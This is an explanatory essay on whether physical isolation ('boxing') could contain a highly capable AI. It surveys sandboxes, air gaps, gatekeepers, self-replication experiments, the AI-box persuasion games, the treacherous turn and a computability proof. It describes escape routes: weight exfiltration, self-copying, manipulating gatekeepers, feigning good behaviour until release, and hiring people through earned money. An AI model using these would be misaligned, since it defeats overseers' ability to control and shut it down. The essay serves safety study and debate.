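# Can Physical Isolation Contain a Highly Capable AI System?

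## What isolating an AI system means, and what such a system runs on

AI boxing, or containment, means confining an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators chose. The box can be software, a room with no network cable, or a rule about who may talk with the system. Developers already use mild forms when they test new models. The long-running dispute is about whether strict forms could contain an AI that outdid people at most intellectual work, and whether its owners could stop it if it got out. Much of the argument depends on what an AI physically is and what it needs in order to run.

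### What a model consists of

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs made of layers of simple units joined by connections of differing strength. During training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The resulting numbers, called weights, are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary hard drive.

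A model does nothing while it is stored as a file on a disk. To run it, someone has to load its weights into the memory of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Each fragment of text the model produces takes another pass through its layers, so the chips need the weights in fast memory. A cheap computer may therefore be able to store a large model that it could not run at a useful speed. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which a cooling system has to remove. A network links the chips to one another and usually to the users. The system also depends on people, including the technicians who replace failed parts and whoever pays for the electricity.

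Running a model also requires software. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what someone needs, besides hardware, to run one: the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units the model reads), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall such a model after releasing it. Boxing by the developer then does little to contain the model, because other people already have copies.

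Developers rarely run a bare model. They combine it with other components, and the result is called a system. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An AI agent is a system with tools, such as a browser or a memory, and software that lets it plan and pursue a goal with little human help. Most of what isolation restricts is in these added components. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system's access, such as an internet connection or a cloud computing account, from its permissions, such as being allowed to run code, make payments and open accounts. An agent with broad access and permissions can do a great deal in the world without its weights being moved.

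Exfiltration means moving a model's weights out of the place where the developer intends to keep them. Either a human thief or an AI can do this. In self-replication, an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself, or of another model, on another machine without human help. This requires suitable chips on that machine as well as the weights.

### Training and inference

Training produces the weights, and inference runs the finished model, for example when someone asks it to plan a trip. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Running one copy of the finished model takes only enough chips to hold the weights and do the arithmetic, for as long as the job lasts.

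Training and inference are easy to confuse because companies do both in the same kind of building. A data centre that answers questions from millions of people does only inference, yet it is huge because it runs a great many copies at once. Training a leading model and serving a large public both require a data centre, but we can infer little from this about what a single copy needs. The size of training clusters therefore doesn't show that an escaped copy would have nowhere to run. Nor does the fact that one copy can run on modest hardware show that it could keep building better versions of itself at the pace of a leading laboratory, since training each successor from scratch would again require a giant cluster.

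Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from refining trained models and from giving them more computing power when they run, which lets "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before answering. The same weights can therefore do better on a hard problem in a data centre than on a machine with little computing power. Other developments reduce the hardware needed in one place. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers have also learned to spread both training and inference across separate processors or sites, which makes a single central facility less necessary.

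### Degrees of isolation

People often use "an isolated AI" to mean quite different arrangements. The loosest is a sandbox, a restricted software environment on a machine that may itself still be online. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) describe two common kinds in *The AGI Containment Problem*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human ability in every area.) One uses operating system features to restrict a program to a listed set of files and resources. The other is a virtual machine, an operating system that runs inside another and has limited control of the hardware. They judged that both add real security, though people were still finding flaws in both at the time. If the sandbox software fails on a connected machine, the AI has a route to the internet.

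A private network is a stricter form of isolation. It joins machines to one another and cuts them off from the public internet, or connects them to it only at a few guarded points. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August of that year that Venado, the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer, had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 model. Researchers at the US National Nuclear Security Administration's laboratories share the machine. An isolated AI may therefore run on a supercomputer and have many users who read its output.

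An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside world. CISA (2020), the US government's cybersecurity agency, requires that there be no physical connection and no automated logical connection. This definition still allows people to move data across by hand. Usually, according to TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, a person copies files to a removable device such as a USB drive and carries it over. Babcock and colleagues add that developers may create unplanned connections to get round a technical problem, and that computers give off radio signals, which organisations outside the military seldom shield. They also think an air gap is inadequate as a test environment because it does not stop a system from tampering with the records its developers rely on or with the machine it runs on. A model trained on text from across the internet also keeps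 the knowledge it gained from that text when it is placed behind an air gap.

Operators can go further and limit the air-gapped machine's output to a short text that one person reads. That person is a gatekeeper if they can talk with the system and have the power to release it. Apart from the hardware, this arrangement depends almost entirely on human judgement. Babcock and colleagues mention an even narrower version, in which the system may only answer a small number of multiple-choice questions. They consider it effective against a system that might talk its way out, but say it would make the system much less useful and much harder to develop and study. They would allow no two-way conversation with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence, and above a higher level they would handle even its log files with great care.

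The most extreme form of isolation is to switch the machine off. Nothing runs, so the AI system can't persuade anyone or test its containment, but it also can't do any useful work. Its weights remain on the disk, where a person can copy them or run them again.

### Keeping a system in, and stopping it

Much of the debate mixes two questions. The first is whether isolation can contain an AI system. The second is whether disconnection, which means cutting off a system's network links, hardware or electricity from outside, can stop one that has already escaped or that its operators no longer want running.

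Confining a system and shutting it down are easily confused because confinement makes shutdown much easier. If a system has never left one building, people can stop it by cutting the power to that building. Babcock and colleagues also connect the two. They mention commentators who are reassured that people can power down the hardware, and they describe containment as the problem of making shutdown work against a system that understands its situation and may look for ways to avoid it.

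Isolation can fail while disconnection still works. For example, an agent might escape a sandbox onto a rented server, only for the hosting company to close the account the same afternoon. The statistician I. J. Good described the reverse case in 1970, in a passage reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. Some people had proposed standing ready to switch off the power supply of an "ultraintelligent" machine. Good thought it was less simple than that, because the machine could recommend who its operators should be, recommend paying them well, and later replace them with robots. The machine would stay isolated throughout, but people would follow its advice until nobody willing to switch it off was in a position to do so.

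Whether isolation can contain an AI system and whether anyone could stop an escaped one are separate questions that need separate evidence. The record of air gaps helps answer only the first. The second depends on who can locate the machines the system runs on, who has authority over them, and what else would stop working if they were shut down.

Both measures exist to prevent loss of control, a situation in which human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI system. Bengio and colleagues add the condition that there is no clear path to regaining control. By their wording, an escaped copy that engineers find and delete within a day would be a containment failure but not a loss of control.

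### From confinement to boxing

Computer scientists studied how to isolate programs long before highly capable AI existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. Total isolation, in which the program keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program, would be sufficient, but Lampson called it "quite impractical". A program can do little without the supervisor, the part of the computer's software that manages storage and processor time, and even routine use of the supervisor can leave traces for another program to read.

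Lampson sorted leaks into three classes. Storage channels are places the supervisor maintains where one program can write and another can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to have, such as the bill for its services, which could carry a few hidden bits. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended as communication, such as the load a program puts on the machine. For the last two classes, Lampson proposed that the customer determine in advance everything that goes into the channels and that the supervisor enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. A customer who found that too expensive could settle for a limit on how much leaks. Lampson argued that a trustworthy supervisor was possible, but doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

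These rules deliberately leave one channel open, the one back to the customer. Lampson considered that the program might give bad answers, and noted that the customer would at least have the evidence for a claim of restitution. In AI boxing, the gatekeeper has the customer's role, and much of the later argument is about this channel.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) answers the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine superhuman machines physically or by rules, then examine and use their results safely. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He compared it to being shut in your house with only limited data access to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, he argued, you could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to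 set you free. At that ratio, five years in the house take a little over two and a half minutes outside. As in Good's story, the escape works because the masters act on what they read, not because a lock breaks. The argument therefore assumes that the masters want the advice enough to follow it, which is its weak point. A speed advantage also probably matters less if they accept only one line a day.

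The word "box" caught on in the following decade. In 2002 Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, discussed keeping an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers, and tried out the idea in a role-playing game with a human gatekeeper. By July he was calling the idea's supporters "AI-boxers" in a mailing-list post, *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002). Later writers took up the term, including Paul Christiano in *On the Difficulty of AI Boxing*, which is listed among the references in the LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a later reference entry by Bloom and Multicore, divides the problem into preventing the system from interacting with the world and preventing it from convincing people to let it out.

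People hold roughly three positions on whether isolation can work. Some think an advanced AI could not escape human control, because it depends on data centres, electricity and storage that people own and can cut off. Others think a sufficiently capable AI would get out anyway, by persuading someone to release it or by finding a flaw nobody had noticed, and would not need a data centre for long. A third group, including Babcock and colleagues, expects no single barrier to be enough but still wants isolation as one of several layers of protection.

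## The view that AI depends too much on infrastructure to escape

Some writers think that an AI model could not escape for long because it depends on people to keep it running, for everything from chips to repairs. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argues along these lines in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*.

### Mueller's case

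Escape is only a small part of Mueller's argument that artificial general intelligence is "an unscientific myth". He attributes the urgency around AI regulation largely to the fear of human extinction. He thinks the myth distracts policymakers from how people use particular AI applications and encourages sweeping controls that could become authoritarian.

Mueller traces the myth to three fallacies. The first is the belief that machine intelligence can become general without limit. The second is anthropomorphism, where people attribute goals, desires and an urge for self-preservation to machines they have built. The third, which he calls omnipotence, is the assumption that a machine that calculates better than people would therefore have unlimited physical power. He had made the same three criticisms in a white paper that his research group presented in the Internet Governance Project's *Did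 AGI write this paper* (2024).

The infrastructure argument concerns whether an AI could be omnipotent. *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, a Neuroscience News piece carrying Georgia Tech's account of the article, says that a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could escape human control only if it had physical means of acting, such as robots, and the power and infrastructure to maintain itself. A data centre alone could not provide these, so the AI would still need people. Mueller adds that the laws of physics limit the size and computing capacity of a machine. Those laws may limit how far an AI could grow, but they have little bearing on whether an existing model could leave its building.

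The charge of anthropomorphism also supports Mueller's conclusion. If an AI pursues only the goals people gave it, it has no motive of its own to escape. Mueller discusses a boat-racing video game in which an AI found it could score more points by circling the course than by winning the race. He blames the scoring, and says computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong.

That seems right about the boat, but it offers little protection against escape. Programmers can reprogram only the copies they can reach. A program also doesn't need desires to spread, as computer viruses show. If an agent copied itself to other machines because someone had specified its reward badly, deleting the copies would be as hard as if it had wanted to survive. Mueller also held that AI does not currently act autonomously, but made that judgement before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company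 Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes the attack as a warning shot.

An AI also would not need to be omnipotent to escape. Wiping out humanity would take enormous physical power, but escaping would take only one suitable machine that nobody was checking. Mueller's argument is therefore more persuasive about extinction than about containment. Anyone using it to argue that AI cannot escape has to explain why a copy could not find such a machine or could not stay on it.

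### Supply chains and file sizes

Shahin Kaveh (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, but does not share Mueller's doubts about machine intelligence. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, has always assumed that machines could outdo the best humans, but disagrees with what people suppose would follow. He mainly criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a superintelligent system kills everyone in 2030, once it has built enough of its own industry. Kaveh replies that moving the material for a machine civilisation around the world takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being caught.

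Kaveh thinks people make this mistake because they treat the world as a chessboard. You can be sure of losing to a much better chess player without knowing which moves will beat you. Many people argue similarly that a superintelligence would find a way even if we can't see what it is. Kaveh thinks this reasoning fails for physical projects, where even a clever planner has to wait for ore, ships and factories. This objection is good if the AI has to build an industry, but much weaker if it only has to move a file, because computer networks already exist to move files quickly.

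In 2026, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly responded to experiments in which AI agents copied models between machines. O'Reilly did not dispute that leading models might manage this, but argued that the transfers would be easy to notice. In remarks to *The Guardian* that Futurism reprinted, O'Reilly said that an AI sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it broke into a new machine would be "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". On a connection of one gigabit per second, sending 100 gigabytes takes more than 13 minutes even if nothing else uses the line, compared with about a fortieth of a second for a three-megabyte virus.

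### The argument in steps

Mueller, Kaveh and O'Reilly each supply a part of the case. Put together in its most convincing form, it runs like this:

1. An AI system can act only while a copy of it is running on suitable hardware.
2. A model capable enough to be dangerous is too large to copy itself from machine to machine without people noticing.
3. The places that could run such a model are few, and people know where they are and who owns them.
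4. The electricity, replacement chips and repairs that keep those places working come from people, who can withhold them.
5. Therefore people can find and stop any such AI, and it cannot stay out of their control for long.

Almost no one disputes the first premise. The next three are factual claims about size, visibility and upkeep, and any one of them could be false even if the others were true. For instance, a model might be easy to copy but able to run in only a few hundred buildings.

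The three claims also differ in how strongly they support the view. If the size claim is true, the AI stays where its developer put it, and the developer can switch it off there. If size is no obstacle but the visibility claim is true, copies can spread only to places where an owner can look for them. The upkeep claim is much weaker without the other two. People would still be supplying a hidden copy with electricity, but they would not know which supply to cut, and cutting all of it would hurt them far more than most escaped programs could.

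The arguments from size and visibility are strongest together. According to them, a model large enough to be dangerous is also conspicuous. Developers can shrink a model so that it runs in many more places, but this usually makes it less capable, so a model small enough to hide could not do much harm. A critic must therefore identify a model that is both small enough to hide and capable enough to do serious harm. The argument is weaker than it was a few years ago because small models keep improving, so anyone who relies on it should expect to recheck it every few months.

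The scale of the newest data centres is the best evidence that AI infrastructure is visible. *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie, 2026) describes an image of Hyperion, the centre that Meta is building in Louisiana, laid over a map of Manhattan. The image, posted by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, shows the centre covering much of the island's width and reaching from Lower Manhattan to north of Central Park. Nobody could hide a building that size, but one program among the thousands running inside it would be easier to hide, and a single unauthorised copy takes up a smaller share of the load in a bigger building.

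The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that the people able to pull the plug would choose to do it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares question this assumption in *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the most powerful AIs run in corporate data centres, and that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. They add that when companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights, the companies found reasons to dismiss each incident, for example that the AI was too incompetent to succeed. All of this could be true even of a model that was far too large to move, in a building everyone could see. Whether a government could force the owner to shut the model down is a separate legal question. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) doubt that American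 authorities could lawfully do so fast enough.

### The comparison with computer viruses

People on both sides compare an escaped AI with a computer virus, because viruses are the one familiar kind of software that has spread out of control. The Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, and ILOVEYOU brought down email systems around the world in 2000. Unplugging any one machine could not end either outbreak, because other machines already held copies. A model is also a file, and a copy works as well as the original.

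The comparison nevertheless favours the infrastructure view in several ways. A typical virus takes up a few megabytes or less, so the 100-gigabyte model in O'Reilly's example is tens of thousands of times larger. A virus can run on almost any computer with the right operating system, including old, forgotten ones, but few such computers have the fast memory that a large model needs. A virus can also use so little processor time that nobody notices. The chips that run leading models are expensive, and their owners often rent them out by the hour. If an AI occupied a rack of them, somebody would lose money, and the electricity meter and cooling system would show the extra load.

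Critics reply that malware (harmful software) also depends entirely on human infrastructure, yet nobody has ever eradicated it. People paid for the electricity that infected computers ran on and often replaced their parts. This gave nobody control over the infections, because the owners didn't know about them and power companies could not cut off infected machines without also cutting off households and offices.

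The reply answers the claim about upkeep, because it shows that people can be unable to get rid of something that depends on them. It does not answer the claims about size and visibility. Malware has lasted because it is small, runs anywhere and goes unnoticed. A large model lacks these properties, and whether a capable AI could have them is the point in dispute.

An escaped AI could also survive without being able to do much. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 onwards, got its instructions from a changing list of web addresses. Companies and security researchers worked out the list and registered or blocked the addresses first, which largely stopped the worm's makers from using it, even though many machines stayed infected for years. An AI that carried its own abilities and did not wait for orders would be harder to neutralise in this way, but it would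 have to run at a useful speed to benefit from those abilities.

Malware has also always had human helpers. Its writers release new versions when the old ones stop working, and some of its victims open attachments after being told not to. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about an AI getting out of control on its own. This is a problem for the upkeep claim, even if supporters of the infrastructure view see it as agreement, because the claim assumes that people would all act together. A criminal who rents servers for a stolen model is providing human upkeep to a system that its developer can't control.

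### What would prove each claim wrong

The size claim would fail if a highly capable model copied itself across an ordinary company's network and the staff monitoring that network missed it. Experiments have already cast doubt on part of the claim by showing that some models can copy themselves. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters installed a working copy of itself on a vulnerable test machine in 33% of attempts. Because the machines were prepared for the test, the result does not settle whether a model capable enough to be dangerous could copy itself unnoticed.

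Researchers at Anthropic tested copying on a network of much weaker machines. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the full copying cycle there, but directed the work from a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to run it. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, concluded that the tests showed no self-replication at all. His conclusion fairly describes the set-up, and it fits the dilemma about size and ability because the model that could do the copying was too large for the machines it was copying to. The researchers expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if past progress continues, though they call this a rough estimate. If such a model then carried out the whole cycle from the devices themselves, the size claim would largely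 fail for models of that ability, though supporters could still make it about stronger ones.

A large cloud company could test visibility by asking a trusted team to start an unauthorised copy of a model under an invented customer's name, then measuring how long its own staff took to find it. If they needed weeks, the claim of visibility would be false in practice, even though everyone knew the address of the building. The claim would also fail if capable models came to run well on ordinary home computers, since there would then be millions of possible hiding places. Anthropic's researchers similarly warn that a replicator on cheap connected devices would have no central point to switch off. Colgan and colleagues treat visibility as a condition that may not hold. They think a power cut would be most wanted for a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, and they list the difficulty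 of physically locating an AI agent among the things that could defeat a shutdown order. Governments could improve visibility, for example by requiring operators of large clusters to register them and admit inspectors.

The evidence needed to refute the upkeep claim depends on how we read it. If it means only that people do the work, it will stay true until machines can run power stations, make chips and repair one another without human help, and robots are still some way from that. But this reading doesn't support the conclusion, and malware is a counterexample. The argument works only if people could knowingly withhold what the AI depends on. This stronger claim would take much less to refute. One AI could refute it by paying for its own hosting for several months with money it had earned online, while the hosting company believed it was a human customer.

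Some supplies are also easier to withhold than others. The essay *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* points out that energy is less concentrated than chips, because many places can generate electricity and data centres can have their own supply on site. Advanced chips are easier to withhold because few factories can make them. But a chip that is already installed can work for years, so refusing to sell replacements would not help people who needed to stop an AI within a week.

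## The view that a capable AI would get out of isolation

People who expect a capable AI to escape usually argue that it would do so through its operators. They accept that the operators might isolate it very well. But the operators have to read its output to get what they want from it, and a system that understood people well enough could use that to get out. A separate argument, from the mathematics of computation, concludes that nobody could contain a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best human minds, even in principle. The argument about people is informal and hard to test. The mathematical argument includes a sound proof, but of a much narrower claim than its conclusion.

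### Why a useful box leaks

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers generalized the argument about people. He imagined developers creating AI inside a virtual world, a simulation whose laws let nothing inside it act on the outside. Developers could watch the systems there and release them only if they proved benign. Chalmers called this ideal the "leakproof singularity". A singularity is a rapid rise in intelligence as each generation of machines designs a better one.

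Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof simulation is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI has to affect us to be useful or even interesting. At a minimum we have to observe it, and then information has left the simulation. The developers will also keep a way to give the system more access, because many of the benefits depend on access. If the system can talk to them, it can describe the diseases it would cure and the people it could save that week. Chalmers thought a system far enough above human level could work out from human psychology which messages would get it released. Even without a conversation, a system that had read human texts might behave in ways that led its observers to let it out.

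Chalmers therefore added the condition that information must not leak in either. Developers should not talk with the system or tell it about people, and should remove any quirks from the simulated world that hint at a designer. Today's developers already break this condition by training their models on an enormous amount of human writing.

Almost by definition, any useful box lets some information out. Whether that is enough to free the system depends on who receives the information and what they do with it. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and it is hard to see how one bit could persuade someone who had already decided how to act on either answer. But this limit weakens with repeated use. Ten thousand answers carry as much data as about 1,250 characters of text, although the operator still chooses the questions.

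Chalmers's claim that escape is almost certain applies to a system as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He was more hopeful about earlier systems and still recommended building them in virtual worlds, where developers would probably have some time to study them before the systems could affect much outside.

The "pointless" half of his conclusion matters more in practice. If an isolated system designs a drug and a company manufactures it, the system has changed the outside world while still isolated. The company could check the design first, but checking becomes harder as the system becomes more capable than the people doing it. I. J. Good's machine, which recommended its own operators, also didn't need to be released to have an effect.

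### The AI-box game

Yudkowsky kept meeting people who planned to leave an AI in its box until it convinced them that it was friendly. They could not imagine anything that would persuade them against their will. He wrote in his 2002 mailing-list post that the point of the AI-box game was "to show that they are wrong".

In the AI-box experiment, two people talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, one playing the AI and the other playing the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper can decide beforehand never to give in, and can answer with logic, nonsense or a flat refusal, or drop out of character. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count.

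The AI player may lie and manipulate but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player cannot lose before the two hours are up, and can continue past the limit if the gatekeeper is willing to keep talking. Both players reveal only the result, unless they agree to publish more.

Yudkowsky played the AI in the first game, against Nathan Russell in March 2002. He staked $10 on that game and $20 on a second with someone else, and both gatekeepers let him out. He described the results as anecdotal evidence. People later offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three more games on those terms. He won the first and lost the next two, bringing his record to three wins in five games, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

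Justin Corwin played far more often than Yudkowsky. According to Bloom and Multicore, he ran 26 games with no time limit and approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him. Bloom and Multicore report that both men got out in many games but not all, and don't say exactly how many times Corwin did.

Tuxedage, a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, lost a first game as the AI in 2013 and then tightened the rules, because the original rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message or read other websites during the game. Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. A third person read the log of the game Tuxedage won as the AI and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

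Two more gatekeepers then paid $300 each to play, and would have paid $750 if they had lost. Both held out, one for two and a half hours and the other for five. Tuxedage later beat another gatekeeper and reported an overall record of three wins and three losses. That total seems to include the win as gatekeeper, which would leave two wins and three losses as the AI.

A more recent game had no money at stake. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes playing against a housemate, Ra, after first dismissing the idea because losing seemed impossible. They talked for about four hours. Datawitch could have stopped after two hours and won, but continued and eventually let Ra out.

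### What the games can show

Yudkowsky was answering people who claimed that no text could persuade them. Even one honest release disproves the general version of that claim, and it also shows that people predict their own resistance badly. Alexei, the gatekeeper who held out for two and a half hours, had given Tuxedage, the AI player, a 2% chance of winning. Afterwards Alexei thought Tuxedage would beat the average person 80% of the time. Tuxedage's own forecasts were no better. Tuxedage had expected a 90% chance of winning that game and an 85% chance of winning the five-hour game, and lost both.

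Nobody can calculate how often persuasion works in these games, because there is no list of all of them. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage together won five of their ten games as the AI, but they are famous in this small community because they won. Tuxedage wrote that the gatekeeper should win by default, and called exceptions a statistical anomaly. Some losses are public, such as the one in *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, an account by an AI player who devised a new strategy and lost. But one reader of Datawitch's post had won as a gatekeeper without reporting it, and suspected that others had done the same.

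The stakes also seem to matter. Yudkowsky won both of his games for $10 and $20, but only one of his three games for thousands of dollars. Tuxedage lost two games with hundreds at risk. These five higher-stakes games are far too few to establish a pattern, and people willing to bet that much may be more stubborn. However, one gatekeeper who had let Yudkowsky out also suggested that the stakes mattered, having gone into the game indifferent to the money and curious about the methods. The gatekeeper doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to hold out, and still favoured boxing.

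A gatekeeper in the game also knows that a person is playing the AI and that releasing it will hurt nobody. Several readers of Datawitch's post objected on these grounds. Two of them offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human player could get them to open the box.

The rules also affect what evidence the gatekeeper has. In the usual version, the AI player can largely invent the background, including how carefully the fictional developers built the system. Alexei thought some backgrounds might oblige a reasonable gatekeeper to release the AI, and got Tuxedage to let the gatekeeper decide those facts instead. A real gatekeeper would have test results and colleagues to consult. The results might be misleading, but the AI would not have written all of them.

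Other differences favour a real AI. Datawitch pointed out that a gatekeeper's job might mean eight hours of conversation every day with a system that thought faster and knew more than Ra. Even if a gatekeeper had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in on any day, the chance of at least one release in a thousand days would be about 63%. If release required two gatekeepers to give in on the same day, and they did so independently, the chance over the same period would fall to about 0.1%. That independence is doubtful, because an argument that persuades one colleague may persuade the other, and they may discuss it. Still, the number of gatekeepers and the length of their exposure matter as much as any one person's willpower.

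A reader of Datawitch's post brought up prisons as another comparison. Prisoners talk with guards every day, often have strong reasons to seek their help, and seldom get out that way. The stakes are real, unlike in the game. But prisoners are not much cleverer than their guards, and prisons do not exist to get useful advice from inmates.

Secrecy makes this harder to judge. Yudkowsky kept his games secret so that people couldn't read a winning argument and say they would have resisted it. The response to *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015), a long account of one game, supports his concern. A reader replied that someone worried about an unfriendly AI would never do what that gatekeeper did. The reader may have been right about that gatekeeper, but a good AI player would have tried a different approach on someone else.

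Without transcripts, however, outsiders can't tell whether an argument would work for a real AI. For example, a gatekeeper might give in because a published win would make people take AI risk more seriously. A real boxed AI couldn't rely on that motive, but the result would look the same. Third parties checked some of Tuxedage's logs, which makes cheating less likely in those games. One reader of Datawitch's post suggested also having a trusted person answer a few specific questions about each log, such as whether the gatekeeper gave in to spread the word about AI safety. Players could then keep embarrassing conversations private while giving others some idea of why the AI won.

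### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares

According to *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides the ways to control a superintelligence into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which tries to shape its goals. Capability control includes boxing, giving the system inferior hardware or data, and setting triggers that shut it down automatically. Bostrom argued that even a minimal channel of communication prevents a complete guarantee of safety, while total isolation gives up the benefits of the system.

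Bostrom also described what he called the treacherous turn. If developers plan to release a boxed system once it has behaved well for long enough, a system that has harmful goals and understands the plan would behave well until it was free. Good behaviour in the box is then weak evidence of good behaviour outside, and it becomes weaker the better the system understands its situation.

The box game does not test this possibility, because its gatekeepers know that the AI player wants to get out. In Bostrom's scenario, even a skeptical, careful gatekeeper may release the system after reading its excellent safety record. Being hard to persuade does not protect a gatekeeper who has already promised to release the system if it passes its tests. Bostrom considered capability control a temporary and auxiliary measure at best, because anyone who hopes to use a superintelligence freely must eventually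 get its goals right.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, when developers were already routinely connecting their models to the internet. The book therefore gives less attention to sealed rooms and argues that an AI without a body can get money and pay people to act for it. It includes a fictional story about an AI called Sable that slips out of its developer's control and works through people who often do not know what they are helping. In this version, the AI can pay people to do ordinary jobs, so it does not need to persuade a gatekeeper to release it.

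Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which method a superintelligence would use. They compare our position to that of the Aztecs, who could not have guessed what Spanish soldiers' guns would do. Kaveh's objection that intelligence cannot speed up mining and shipping applies much less to persuasion, because sending a message does not require a supply chain and the people who receive it can already do physical work and spend money.

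But the comparison with a far stronger opponent has a different weakness, because a gatekeeper can refuse to talk to the AI, just as anyone can refuse to play a brilliant chess player. Like Vinge's argument, this one assumes that the AI's owners want its help. That is plainly true of commercial AI today. It would be less certain for a government laboratory that kept one dangerous system for study and could ignore most of what it wrote.

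Chalmers and Bostrom also don't give a measurable threshold for how capable a system would have to be to get out. A system that is good at mathematics or programming may not be equally good at manipulating a trained person. Measurements of how well existing models persuade people are much more direct evidence on this question than games between humans.

### The computability argument

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to settle the question without assuming anything about persuasion. Their argument builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

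His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program called Halt could always determine whether a program will stop or loop forever. Someone could then write a second program that uses Halt to check what it will do when run on its own code, and then does the opposite. It loops forever if Halt's answer is that it will stop, and it stops if Halt's answer is that it will loop. Halt is wrong in both cases, so no program like Halt can exist.

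Alfonseca and colleagues carry this over to safety. They represent a superintelligent machine as a program, R, that receives the state of the world, D, as its input. They suppose that a function called Harm(R, D) can always decide whether running R on D would harm people. A second function, Control, then blocks the program if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no. The proof shows that Harm cannot exist:

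1. Suppose that Harm(R, D) always finishes and always gives the right answer, for every program R and every input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out a routine that certainly harms people.
3. Running T on I harms nobody by itself, because T has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and does not if T runs forever.
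4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm with the input (T, I). The answer is yes exactly when T halts on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

This is a standard way to prove that a problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers every instance correctly in finite time. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to AI by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input can include anything such a program might receive, and that it can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

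*Superintelligence cannot be contained* also cites Rice's theorem, proved by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Superintelligence would be such a property, so the paper adds that we might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge points out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the core of the argument is therefore nearly seventy years old.

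### What the theorem leaves open

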